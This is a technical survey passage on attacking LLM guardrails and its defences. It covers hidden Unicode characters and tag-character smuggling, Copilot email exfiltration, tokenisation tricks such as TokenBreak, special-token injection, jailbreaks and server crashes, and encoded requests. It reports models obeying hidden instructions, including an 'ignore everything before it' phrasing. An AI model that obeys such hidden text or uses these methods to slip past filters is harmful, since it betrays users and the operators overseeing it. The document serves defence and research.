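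*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that messages with invisible or lookalike characters arrived intact over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS.

### From garbled words to hidden messages

Fraudsters used these tricks long before researchers tried them on language models. The earliest case that Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found for *Bad Characters* (2021) was a fake PayPal address from July 2000 that used a capital "I" in place of the "l". *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from 2018 that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

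Boucher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on eight commercial and open-source models that did tasks such as translation and toxic comment detection. A search program tried different changes to the text and kept the most damaging ones. It needed only the model's output, so it also worked on commercial services. One change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three broke most of the models.

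In one of their examples, the screen displays "Send money to account 1234", but the digits are stored in reverse order behind a direction control, so the French translation names account 4321. In another, a Cyrillic "а" in "paypal" made Google Translate produce the Russian word for "father". Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, perhaps because its tokeniser discarded them, while lookalikes and reordering reduced its performance by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues also tested backspace characters, which remove text from the display but leave it in the stored message. These are harder to use in practice because copying and pasting usually drops the deleted text.

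In these experiments, the characters only disrupted the input. Many models at the time replaced an unfamiliar character with an "unknown" token, losing what it stood for. Many newer tokenisers can represent any character, which lets a model read a message written in characters that people can't see.

On 11 January 2024 the security researcher Riley Goodside used tag characters to demonstrate this on ChatGPT. According to Cisco, the method works because the tokeniser splits each tag character into pieces from which the model can recover the ordinary letter. Others soon found that Twitter's Grok was also vulnerable. Cisco saw little sign at the time that anyone other than researchers was using the method, but expected criminals to adopt it.

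Later that year the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden characters could also carry information out of a system. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack in which a malicious email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to search the victim's other emails and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. If the victim clicked the link, the information went to the attacker. A filter that checked only incoming text for hidden characters could have missed the leak.

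### How vendors responded

Rehberger reported to Microsoft on 17 January 2024 that Copilot could produce hidden text, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. It opened a case in February, after he showed that the attack could steal sales data, and by July the attack had stopped working. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot should not interpret or display tag characters, run tools automatically, or show clickable links. He noticed that links no longer appeared, but Microsoft never explained what else it had changed, so other companies could not learn from the fix.

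By 2025, the large providers differed in how their chatbots handled hidden tag characters. FireTail, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, tested several chatbots. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes one of the tests, which used a calendar invitation. The event's title looked normal to the victim, but Gemini also read the hidden text when it described the event.

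FireTail reported the attack to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google regarded the attack as social engineering, which works by tricking a person, and left responsibility with the user. That argument is hard to apply to the calendar example, because the victim cannot see the hidden text and only has to ask an assistant about an event.

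AWS and Cisco have published code that removes tag characters. AWS also suggests a guardrail setting that blocks messages containing them, but warns that the setting does not clean the text and may block harmless messages. Developers who build on a model still have to do much of the work of applying these measures.

### How much the guardrails miss

Removal matters because many guardrails fail on altered text. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrails with several hundred prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, altering each prompt in 12 ways. Most of these changes used unusual Unicode characters, and a few were simpler, such as replacing letters with numbers. The table shows the share of prompts each guardrail missed before the changes and the average share it missed afterwards.

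| Guardrail | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| ProtectAI detector, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| ProtectAI detector, version 2 | 16% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
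| Nvidia NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | Not tested | Not tested | 13% | 73% |

Azure Prompt Shield missed 72% of the altered injections, but it also missed 41% of the originals, so the character changes account for less than half of its misses. Meta's filter caught almost all injections until the text was altered, so it is a clearer example of a filter that depends on normal spelling.

Text hidden behind an emoji got past every guardrail every time. Tag characters succeeded with 90% of injections and 82% of jailbreaks. Zero-width characters, lookalikes, full-width letters and added accents succeeded less often, averaging between 44% and 76%. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector resisted nearly all the methods, but emoji and tag characters still got past it often. Hackett and colleagues think differences in training data explain much of the variation between guardrails, though they did not test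 this.

These are miss rates for the guardrails alone. Hackett and colleagues checked that some altered prompts still worked, but they acknowledge they did not measure how much the changes weakened the original attack. This omission matters most for hidden text, which the main model may also be unable to read.

### Whether models follow hidden text

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often five models followed hidden instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions came with an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, written in invisible zero-width or tag characters. The system prompts ranged from saying nothing about the hidden text to giving complete rules for decoding it. Every test ran both with and without a tool for running Python code. A response counted as compliant if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Graves graded 8,308 responses, including control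 responses to questions with no hidden text.

| Model | Followed hidden text, no tools | Followed hidden text, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These rates combine all the versions of the system prompt. (The paper's text ranks the models by a lower set of figures, which it describes as results with tools. They are close to the averages of the two columns above, so they probably combine both conditions.)

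Tools help because a model can write a short program to decode the characters instead of reading them directly. But the rates with tools overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or email. Three of the four system prompts told the model that there was hidden text, and Graves assumes that an attacker who controls only a document can't give the model such hints. With no hints and no tools, compliance was at most 1.1%. With tools but no hints, it ranged from 0% to 11%. A rate of 11% is far below 71%, but it is still serious for an agent that reads thousands of pages.

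The kind of character also mattered. With tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48–68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost no instructions in tag characters but about 70% in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenisers or training data differ. Alternatively, OpenAI may remove tag characters before the model receives them, which would fit FireTail's result for ChatGPT.

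The result for Claude is harder to reconcile with FireTail's finding that Claude appeared to remove tag characters, since the model clearly received them in this study. Graves used the API, so one explanation is that only the consumer app removed the characters. Developers who use an API should test this themselves instead of relying on a report about a chatbot.

The hidden instructions were harmless, so the study measured whether models follow hidden text, not whether they would do something dangerous as a result. One version phrased the instruction as an order to ignore everything before it. This lowered compliance in Claude Opus 4 from 32.0% to 23.9% and in GPT-5.2 from 11.8% to 6.1%, perhaps because training had made them more resistant to such language. But it raised compliance in Claude Sonnet 4 from 43.7% to 59.6%.

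### What normalisation can and can't fix

NFC, one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms, combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character if Unicode has one. NFKC, another standard form, does this too, and also replaces many characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, such as the wide letters used in some East Asian text. Neither removes zero-width characters or replaces letters from one alphabet with letters from another.

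| Versions that look alike | Code points | What makes them identical |
|---|---|---|
| "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | U+00E9, or U+0065 then U+0301 | NFC or NFKC |
| Full-width "Ａ" and plain "A" | U+FF21 and U+0041 | NFKC, but not NFC |
| Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" | U+0430 and U+0061 | A table of lookalikes |
| "owl" with and without a zero-width space | The first has an extra U+200B | Removal of the invisible character |

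A visitor's phone and a museum's catalogue may encode the last letter of "owl café" differently. A search program that compares code points would not match the two phrases until it applied NFC to both. Applying NFC is safe in almost all text because the result looks the same and means the same.

NFKC is more aggressive. It turns full-width "ＯＷＬ" into "OWL", which is usually what a filter needs, but it also turns the superscript in "10²" into an ordinary digit, giving "102". Applying it to everything a model reads could introduce errors into scientific documents. One solution is to use NFKC only on the filter's copy, provided the main model's copy gets enough other cleaning.

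To match the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", a program needs the tables that accompany Unicode Technical Standard 39. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that one lists characters meant to look identical and another lists characters people often confuse. The tables are better suited to comparing two pieces of text than to rewriting one. They treat "m" and "rn" as alike, so a program that used them to rewrite text could turn "warm" into "warrn".

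Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a" would corrupt ordinary Russian text. A safer rule replaces lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. This rule misses lookalike words written entirely in one alphabet. For example, the Russian word "сор", which means litter, looks just like the English word "cop", and only the surrounding text shows which one the writer meant.

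### The cost of removing invisible characters

Removing every invisible character is simple, and for many uses it is enough. A tool that answers questions about train times loses little if a flag emoji changes. AWS notes that without tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales become plain black flags. Graves warns that removing all zero-width characters would also break some combined emoji and some text in Indic scripts, such as those used for Hindi and Bengali. A family emoji could split into separate people, and some letters could lose their correct shape.

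Graves therefore recommends that filters look for the patterns that hidden messages produce instead of removing whole categories of characters. Cisco's detection rule similarly counts tag characters and triggers only when there are more than a single flag would need, but two adjacent English flags are enough to trigger it. A more precise filter could keep tag characters only where they complete a recognised flag, and joiners only between emoji or in scripts that need them.

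If an operator cleans only the copy of the text that goes to the filter, a hidden message still reaches the main model but the filter can't see it, which makes detection harder than with no cleaning. The operator therefore has to remove the hidden characters from the model's copy too, or have the filter inspect them separately.

Removing hidden characters carelessly can create new ones. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and AWS found that cleaning the text once can bring leftover halves together to form a new tag character. Its Java code therefore discards stray halves and repeats the cleaning until the text stops changing.

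As an alternative to rules about individual characters, Boucher and colleagues tested turning the text into an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. In their translation tests, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used lookalikes. But OCR errors lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, and the extra processing takes time. *When Vision Fails* (2023) later showed that attackers could also target the OCR step with accents and similar marks.

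### Measured gains from cleaning

Several recent studies have measured the benefit of simpler text cleaning. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a small Polish safety classifier and put a cleaning step in front of it. The step replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into the letters they stand for.

One study altered 520 harmful Polish prompts in six ways and compared a classifier's F1 scores, which combine how many harmful cases it finds with how often its alarms are correct. The average F1 over five categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.496 on the original prompts, 0.405 on the altered ones and 0.473 after cleaning. Cleaning reduced the share of individual category decisions that differed from those on the original text from 8.7% to 3.0%. For lookalikes alone, that share fell from 5.5% to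 zero.

Górski and colleagues point out that they designed the cleaning step to reverse changes they generated themselves, and that they trained the classifier on half of those changes. The result shows that the step handles known changes, but not how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. Cleaning also can't do better than the classifier behind it, and 0.496 is a modest score. The team chose not to restore missing accents, because a program could guess them wrongly and the classifier already coped well without them.

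In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) provide a better test of changes the defender has not anticipated. They studied Laya, a small open model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages. Heavy use of zero-width spaces made one version of Laya lose 72% of its correct answers, and full-width letters made it lose 71%. A right-to-left control character, which leaves nearly all the tokens unchanged, made it lose only 2.6%. Across 16 kinds of change, the loss of correct answers closely followed the increase in the number of tokens.

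They then compared two cleaning programs on 12 Unicode tricks. They had written the narrow program with only a few kinds of attack in mind and finalized its code before running the others. It reduced the share of correct answers lost from 34.9% to 23.7%. The broad program applied NFKC, removed all invisible formatting characters and replaced Greek as well as Cyrillic lookalikes, which reduced the loss to 1.5%. Neither program changed the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

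The 1.5% figure is encouraging, but Khan and P wrote the broad program knowing which kinds of attack they would test, so they treat it as an upper limit for rules of this type. The test texts were also synthetic and contained few emoji sequences and little technical notation, which broad cleaning tends to damage. More generally, a cleaning program should cover whole categories of characters where it can do so without damaging legitimate text, because a list of known tricks goes out of date.

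Extra training helped much less. When Khan and P trained Laya on text with typos, lookalikes and zero-width spaces, the loss from the 12 Unicode tricks fell by only 3.7 percentage points. For a small model like this one, removing strange characters is far easier than training the model to handle them.

### Chinese writing

Cleaning is less effective when the disguise consists of ordinary characters. Many Chinese characters are made of parts that are also characters. A writer can split 加 ("add") into 力 and 口, and a Chinese reader will usually still recognise it. Neither NFC nor NFKC rejoins the parts. A writer can also replace them with the similar-looking Japanese symbols カ and ロ. A lookalike table might turn these back into 力 and 口, but it wouldn't combine them into 加.

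*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how such changes affect content moderation by 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared each model's decisions on 980 harmful and harmless examples with the same model's decisions on altered versions. People who saw the altered characters one at a time identified the original character in 99% of cases.

Across 176,916 comparisons, the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions that had been correct on the original text. The rate of missed harmful posts rose by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.7. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because many wrong decisions became right. The changes seem to have made the models' judgements unstable rather than simply pushing them towards approving everything. The correct answers were sometimes debatable too, since the two people who labelled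 each example often disagreed at first.

Altering the words that made a post harmful left 77.3% of correct decisions unchanged, compared with 81.6% for altering the surrounding words. This suggests that much of the problem lies in recognising the harmful words.

Warning the models about disguised characters hardly helped. With text input, the share of correct decisions the models kept despite the disguise rose from 76.2% to 77.6% when it used symbols from other scripts, and from 83.6% to 84.6% when it only split characters into parts. Fewer of the models could accept images. For those, showing the text as an image appeared to help with symbols from other scripts but to make split characters harder to read, which suggests that image input is not a complete solution.

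Wang and colleagues advise moderators not to treat unusual writing as a sign of harm. People mix scripts and change characters to joke, write in dialect or decorate text, so blocking anything that looks odd would block these harmless uses too. The rise in false alarms suggests that some models already tend to treat unusual writing as harmful.

### Comparing versions and showing what is hidden

An operator can also keep the raw text and compare it with the cleaned text. A difference between them means little by itself, because cleaning also changes harmless messages, such as one with a Scottish flag emoji. A change in the filter's decision is more informative. If the filter accepts the raw text but rejects the cleaned text, someone may have used lookalikes to disguise a request. Cleaning deletes hidden messages, so the filter has to examine the removed characters to detect them.

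*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) similarly recommends that AI systems in general treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until they have classified it again. None of the studies above measured how many attacks a comparison of raw and cleaned text would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise. The comparison also requires running the filter twice whenever the two versions differ.

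The closest evidence comes from Khan and P, who tried to detect attacks by deleting the names of Laya's options from the text and checking whether its answer changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this worked well for unfamiliar attacks that used ordinary sentences (0.95), but not for Unicode tricks and padding (0.46). The edit has to target the feature that the attack depends on. Unicode cleaning targets invisible characters and lookalikes, so comparing answers before and after cleaning might detect those attacks better.

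Logs could help incident investigators by making hidden characters visible, for example by showing "Meeting [40 hidden characters]". Ordinary logs often display text as a user would see it, so an investigator may see only a smiling emoji where the model received a long message. FireTail (2026) recommends recording and inspecting the raw input, which is sound advice even though the company sells a product that does this.

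Web browsers have long guarded against lookalike addresses. If an address contains a Cyrillic "а", most browsers display it in a coded form that looks nothing like the familiar name. Boucher and colleagues suggest that programs could similarly warn users about direction controls. Such warnings would often be false alarms in Arabic or Hebrew text, and they offer no protection when an agent reads a web page and acts on it before a person has seen it.

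## Token boundaries and control tokens

An attacker can disguise a request without unusual characters, because a small change in ordinary spelling can alter how a tokeniser splits a word. A filter may then fail to recognise the word even though the main model still understands it. A separate weakness involves special tokens, which mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. If the software converts a user's text into these tokens, the user can change the structure of the conversation or, on some servers, crash the software. Careful engineering can remove most of this second weakness, but the first has only partial remedies.

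### Misspellings that change the split

*TokenBreak* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers, which operators use to detect prompt injection, toxic language and spam. The attack adds letters to some words in a message. The person or model that receives the message can still understand it, but the classifier mislabels it.

The result depends on how the tokeniser chooses its splits. WordPiece, which the older language model BERT uses, takes the longest piece it knows from the start of a word, then the longest piece from what remains. Byte pair encoding merges symbols in the order it learned during training. Neither method goes back to reconsider an early choice. A third method, Unigram, compares complete ways of splitting the text and picks the most probable:

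$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Here *s* is a possible split and *p(t)* is the probability that the tokeniser has learned for token *t*.

Suppose someone types "sowl" by mistake, and the vocabulary contains "s", "so", "owl" and "wl". WordPiece splits it into "so" and "wl", so the classifier never receives the token for "owl". Unigram chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. With invented probabilities of 0.01 for "so", 0.00001 for "wl", 0.005 for "s" and 0.001 for "owl", the product is 0.0000001 for "so" and "wl", and 0.000005 for "s" and "owl". Unigram therefore chooses "s" and "owl", which has a product 50 times higher, and the classifier receives the token for "owl".

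In the *TokenBreak* tests, the attack succeeded 55.62% of the time on average against classifiers with WordPiece tokenisers. It also worked against classifiers with byte pair encoding, but never against those with Unigram. These success rates cover only the classifier. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, a summary for the security company HiddenLayer, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) traced the weakness to the tokeniser. A model's family usually determines its tokeniser, so an operator can often tell whether a classifier is at risk without testing it.

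The proposed fix puts a Unigram tokeniser in front of the existing classifier, which needs no retraining. The fix reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. More than a third of the successful attacks still worked, perhaps because the classifier had not been trained on text split this way.

A classifier built with Unigram from the start can still misclassify malicious prompts because of its tokeniser, as Chester (2025) found with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 in *Tokenization Confusion*. According to the filter's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta had refined its tokenisation to resist manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens. The 0% result in *TokenBreak* is good evidence that Unigram filters resist one kind of alteration, but it doesn't show that they will recognise every altered prompt.

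The detector in *Broken-Token* divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and treats a low score as a warning sign, because unfamiliar text usually breaks into more, shorter tokens. The word "young" scores 5 if it is a single token, while the typo "youneg", with six characters in two tokens, scores 3. This method suits prompts written entirely in an unusual form, but it is likely to work less well when only a few words have changed. A message of 200 characters and 45 tokens scores 4.44. If a misspelling adds one letter and one token, the score falls only to 4.37, a change too small to stand out from normal variation.

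### One text, many valid splits

A tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokeniser splits into "p" and "enguin", though its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

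Geh and colleagues first tested whether models could understand these alternatives. They gave small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 a set of 15 multiple-choice questions, each split in many unusual ways. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one, so a model could often still understand a question split in an unfamiliar way.

The researchers then searched for ways to split harmful requests into tokens that made a compliant answer more likely, without changing the text. A grading program scored each answer from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a relevant and compliant one. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 on Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 on Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 on OLMo 2. The relative increases were large, but most answers were still far from full compliance. On Gemma 2 and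 OLMo 2, at least one existing attack scored considerably higher.

The unusual splits also got past guardrails more often. Llama Guard missed 3.27% of the AdvBench requests in their standard form and 16.15% with the unusual splits. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, missed 53.27% in standard form and 63.27% with the unusual splits, so the splits explain only a small part of its failures.

Geh and colleagues' explanation is an example of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. A model learns the meaning of many fragments in general training, but safety training contains only the standard splits, so the same text split differently can fall outside what safety training covered. Geh and colleagues suggest including safety in general training, but they did not test this.

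The attack requires unusually extensive access. Finding an effective split required the model's logits, and using it requires an interface that accepts token numbers instead of text. A chatbot accepts only text and tokenises it in the standard way, which removes the attacker's chosen split. Someone who has the weights has enough access but also has simpler options. The main practical concern is therefore a hosted service that accepts token numbers.

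Geh and colleagues also reported higher success for prompt injection, but in that experiment the attacker added ready-made tokens to another person's request. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can't normally do this, because the page reaches the system as text.

A service that accepts tokens can convert them to text and tokenise the text again. This removes unusual splits, but it can also alter legitimate input because different tokens may represent the same text. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Accepting only text is simpler, but some customers need to submit tokens for fine-tuning or for computing embeddings.

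### Matching the filter to the model

A filter works best if it recognises the same words as the main model, but a shared tokeniser does not guarantee this. Llama Guard uses the same tokeniser as Llama 3, yet it missed about five times as many requests when Geh and colleagues gave it the unusual splits. The two models have different training, so they can interpret the same tokens differently.

Operators can test for this mismatch with harmless text. A museum could misspell some questions about owls, then check whether its topic filter still labels them as questions about birds and whether the main model still answers them correctly. If the model answers a misspelled question correctly but the filter mislabels it, a disguised request might get through in the same way. The test should use the text exactly as each component receives it, after any cleaning, because differences in cleaning can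 matter as much as differences in tokenisers. None of these studies measured how many attacks such tests would prevent.

Developers could also train a classifier on the same text split in several ways, so that it learns to give each version the same label. There is little direct evidence for this approach, though it seems sensible. The fix in *TokenBreak* changed the tokeniser instead. In Khan and P's experiments on Unicode tricks, extra training with typos and invisible characters helped far less than cleaning the text. Training may help more with ordinary misspellings, which are harder to clean because a program may not know which word the writer intended. A developer would need to test the classifier on changes that the training did not include.

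### When typed text becomes structure

Each special token in a chat template has a written form, a string of ordinary characters that people can type. If a user's message contains that string, many tokenisers convert it to the special token. The model then receives the same token ID as it would from the operator's template and can't distinguish between the two sources.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, illustrates the safe alternative with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokeniser converts the marker for an assistant's turn into a single token, number 32001. The `split_special_tokens` setting, which Hugging Face added to its software in August 2023, splits the same characters into six ordinary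 tokens. A user can then ask what the marker means without starting a new turn.

David C's warning about commands and data still applies to ordinary words, since an operator and an attacker can write the same sentence. But the software can reserve certain token IDs and make sure user text never produces them.

### Measured effects on safety

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a prompt does not follow the template a model learned in training. They sent 520 harmful requests to eight models. When they removed the template entirely, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 50.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 6.3% to 76.9% on GPT-3.5, as judged by a guardrail model. When they replaced Llama 3's template with one from another model, the rate was at most 1.5%. Llama 3's safety training therefore carried over to other chat formats but not to text with no format.

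Jiang and colleagues could not run this test on Gemini and Claude because those models' interfaces did not let customers remove the template. They also tested prompts that supplied the opening of the model's answer, a form of prefill (covered in the section on token probabilities). These prompts worked to some extent on all eight models.

They compared several defences on Vicuna 7B, an open model that was among the easiest to attack. The table shows success rates for the three kinds of prompt, along with each version's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10.

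| Defence | Template removed | Template replaced | Start of answer supplied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 88.5–89.4% | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3–86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks tokens | 55.0% | 3.3% | 83.7–90.0% | 5.93 |
| Training on attacks, 5 passes | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1–30.8% | 6.15 |
| Training on attacks, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9–6.4% | 6.02 |

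Jiang and colleagues concluded that training on attacks works but significantly reduces performance. This loss looks more acceptable next to the alternatives. The reminder reduced helpfulness nearly as much and SafeDecoding reduced it more, yet neither stopped prompts that supplied the start of an answer. However, the training results may be optimistic, because the team trained on 60% of its attack examples and tested on the rest, so the test included only kinds of attack already used in training.

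The choice of judge also affected the results. Without a defence or a template, Vicuna avoided the usual refusal phrases in 90.6% of cases, but the guardrail model classified only 40.4% of its answers as harmful. Searching only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have more than doubled the reported success rate.

In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that put special tokens in text sent to online services. These services wrap the user's message in their own template, which disrupts simpler attacks. They designed a method that still worked and tested it on five open-weight models hosted by Poe and HuggingChat. They also attacked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 through their APIs without typing any special tokens, because an API customer can submit an invented conversation as separate turns and the provider's software adds the tokens.

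The average success rate across the seven services was 59.8%, compared with 22.3% for the same requests sent plainly. The highest rate was 94.1%, on Poe's hosted version of Llama 3.1 405B. The rate was 55.5% on GPT-4.1 and 59.1% on Claude Opus 4.

The high rate for plain requests is partly due to the test set, which covers 44 categories of varying severity. It includes requests for a rental contract for a house in New Jersey and a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Compared with other attacks, this one was particularly successful on requests for false advertising and legal advice. The average therefore shows that the method changes what models agree to do, but it is a poor guide to how often they would help with something dangerous.

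Zhu and colleagues also tested three guardrails with models they ran locally. Llama Guard 3 flagged 80.2% of the prompts in the basic attack but only 19.4% in a version designed to get past guardrails. Like *TokenBreak*, that version exploited the gap in comprehension between the filter and the main model. Some attacks that got past the filter failed on the main model, but the average success rate with Llama Guard 3 in place was still 51.5%.

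### Special tokens that crashed servers

Injected special tokens can also crash inference servers, the programs that run a model and return its answers. At the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed in *Token Injection* that a text message containing certain special tokens could crash widely used ones. One server often handles requests from hundreds of people, so a crash can interrupt service for many users.

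The flaws they described affected models that accept images or video. These models use special tokens as placeholders for visual data in the text. When a message contained these tokens but no image or video, the server looked for data that did not exist. In vLLM and Ollama, a single request could crash the engine. In TensorRT-LLM, one request corrupted the server's internal state and the next crashed the process running on the graphics card.

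The Black Hat abstract *Token Injection* (2025) also lists SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face TGI among the affected programs. The affected platforms were NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI and OpenRouter. The abstract mentions interrupted chats and contaminated context as well as crashes. Ding and colleagues looked for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, but they had no access to the platforms' internal code and called for deeper investigation.

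They had reported the problems in July and August 2025. The table shows the responses by the time of the talk.

| Software or company | Response |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI and Ollama | No response |
| MLX | Not considered a vulnerability |
| Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft | Fixed |
| Meta | Classed as users disrupting their own service |

A later record suggests that many vLLM servers remained at risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry published on 12 May 2026 in a public database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.6.1 onward, but before 0.20.0, as affected. The talk had already described vLLM as fixed, and the entry does not explain the discrepancy. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits Ding and Xu with the discovery and says some installations lose capacity until someone restarts them by hand.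 Operators should go by the version number and run 0.20.0 or later.

OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, and lists an effect on availability but none on confidentiality. The score may understate the flaw's importance to a business that depends on one shared server.

### Keeping user text out of the template

The safe encoding that Willison described has existed since 2023, but Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models have it switched on. They add that inference servers fail to start if someone enables it. One likely reason is that many programs combine the template and the user's message into a single piece of text before tokenising it. The setting then can't distinguish the template's markers from the user's, so it would turn both into ordinary text.

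The remedy is to add the role markers separately from the user's text. For the owl question, the software would first tokenise "Where do young owls sleep?" by itself, with conversion to special tokens turned off. It would then add the numbers for the opening and closing markers from a fixed list that users can't change. Tool results, web pages and uploaded documents need the same treatment, because an attacker may have written them. Developers can test this by including each reserved string in a harmless message and checking that the tokenised message contains no special token numbers. Willison thought that Hugging Face's standard template function should handle such strings correctly but wanted confirmation, so that function is worth testing too.

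Many services may find it easier to delete reserved strings. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on four open models, deletion reduced the attack's average success rate by 35.6 percentage points, to 26.4%. They could restore most of the attack's strength on open-weight models by replacing the deleted tokens with ordinary ones. This required access to the model's internal token values, so it does not work on models whose values are private.

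Deletion also damages legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about chat templates. And removing a string can join the characters around it into a new reserved string, as AWS found with tag characters. Encoding the string as ordinary text avoids both problems. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how well encoding would resist their attack, and a model might still respond to text that resembles a marker. Ackerman and Panickssery included such substitute markers in their training data for this reason.

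Correctly encoded markers identify who wrote each part of a conversation, but the model may not act on that information. Willison, in *13 posts tagged "tokenization"*, summarises a 2026 study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted user input. Safe encoding stops a user from forging a special token, but persuasive text inside a correctly marked message can still influence the model.

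It also would not have stopped the attacks on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, where the provider's software added genuine markers to invented turns. A provider could store each conversation on its own servers and refuse any assistant turn its model did not write, but that would inconvenience developers who use invented turns as harmless examples of the style they want. A less restrictive provider could accept those turns but have the guardrail check the whole conversation and treat every part the customer supplied as untrusted.

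To prevent crashes, the server should also compare the number of image and video placeholders in a request with the number of files it received, and reject the request if they differ. An error in one request should end only that request, so that a similar flaw elsewhere in the software doesn't interrupt service for everyone else.

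## Encoded, enciphered and split-up requests

A model can often understand a request written in Morse code, as a string of numbers, backwards or in scattered pieces, and may answer it even though it would refuse the same request in plain words. The main explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. Stronger models can read more of these disguised requests, but some also resist such attacks well. Filters that decode a request before checking it stop many attacks, but attackers can keep inventing new disguises, so operators also need to check the model's answers.

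### Five ways to disguise a word

An encoding such as Morse code uses a public mapping, so anyone can reverse it. A cipher also needs a key, such as the number of places each letter shifts along the alphabet. Attackers use both for the same purpose, so the table groups the published methods by what they change, with "owl" as the example.

| What changes | "Owl" in disguise | What a filter has to do |
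|---|---|---|
| The alphabet | "--- .-- .-.." in Morse code, or "bjy" if each letter moves 13 places | Replace each symbol, using the right table |
| The order of the letters | "lwo" | Put the letters back in order |
| The numeric form | "111 119 108", the three code points in decimal | Turn the numbers back into characters |
| The word boundaries | "o w l", or "ow" and "l" in different places | Find the pieces and join them |
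| The layout | Large letters drawn with rows of symbols, or a picture of the word | Read the shapes |

Base64, a common way to send files as plain text, belongs with the numeric forms. It regroups the underlying bits and gives each group a character, so "owl" becomes "b3ds".

An attacker can also split a whole request across several sentences, documents or messages, none of which looks harmful alone. A simple program can rejoin "o w l", but a filter has to interpret the meaning of a scattered request to reassemble it. Tests by Fu and colleagues showed that the main model may also fail to refuse a request it has pieced together.

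### Abilities that safety training did not cover

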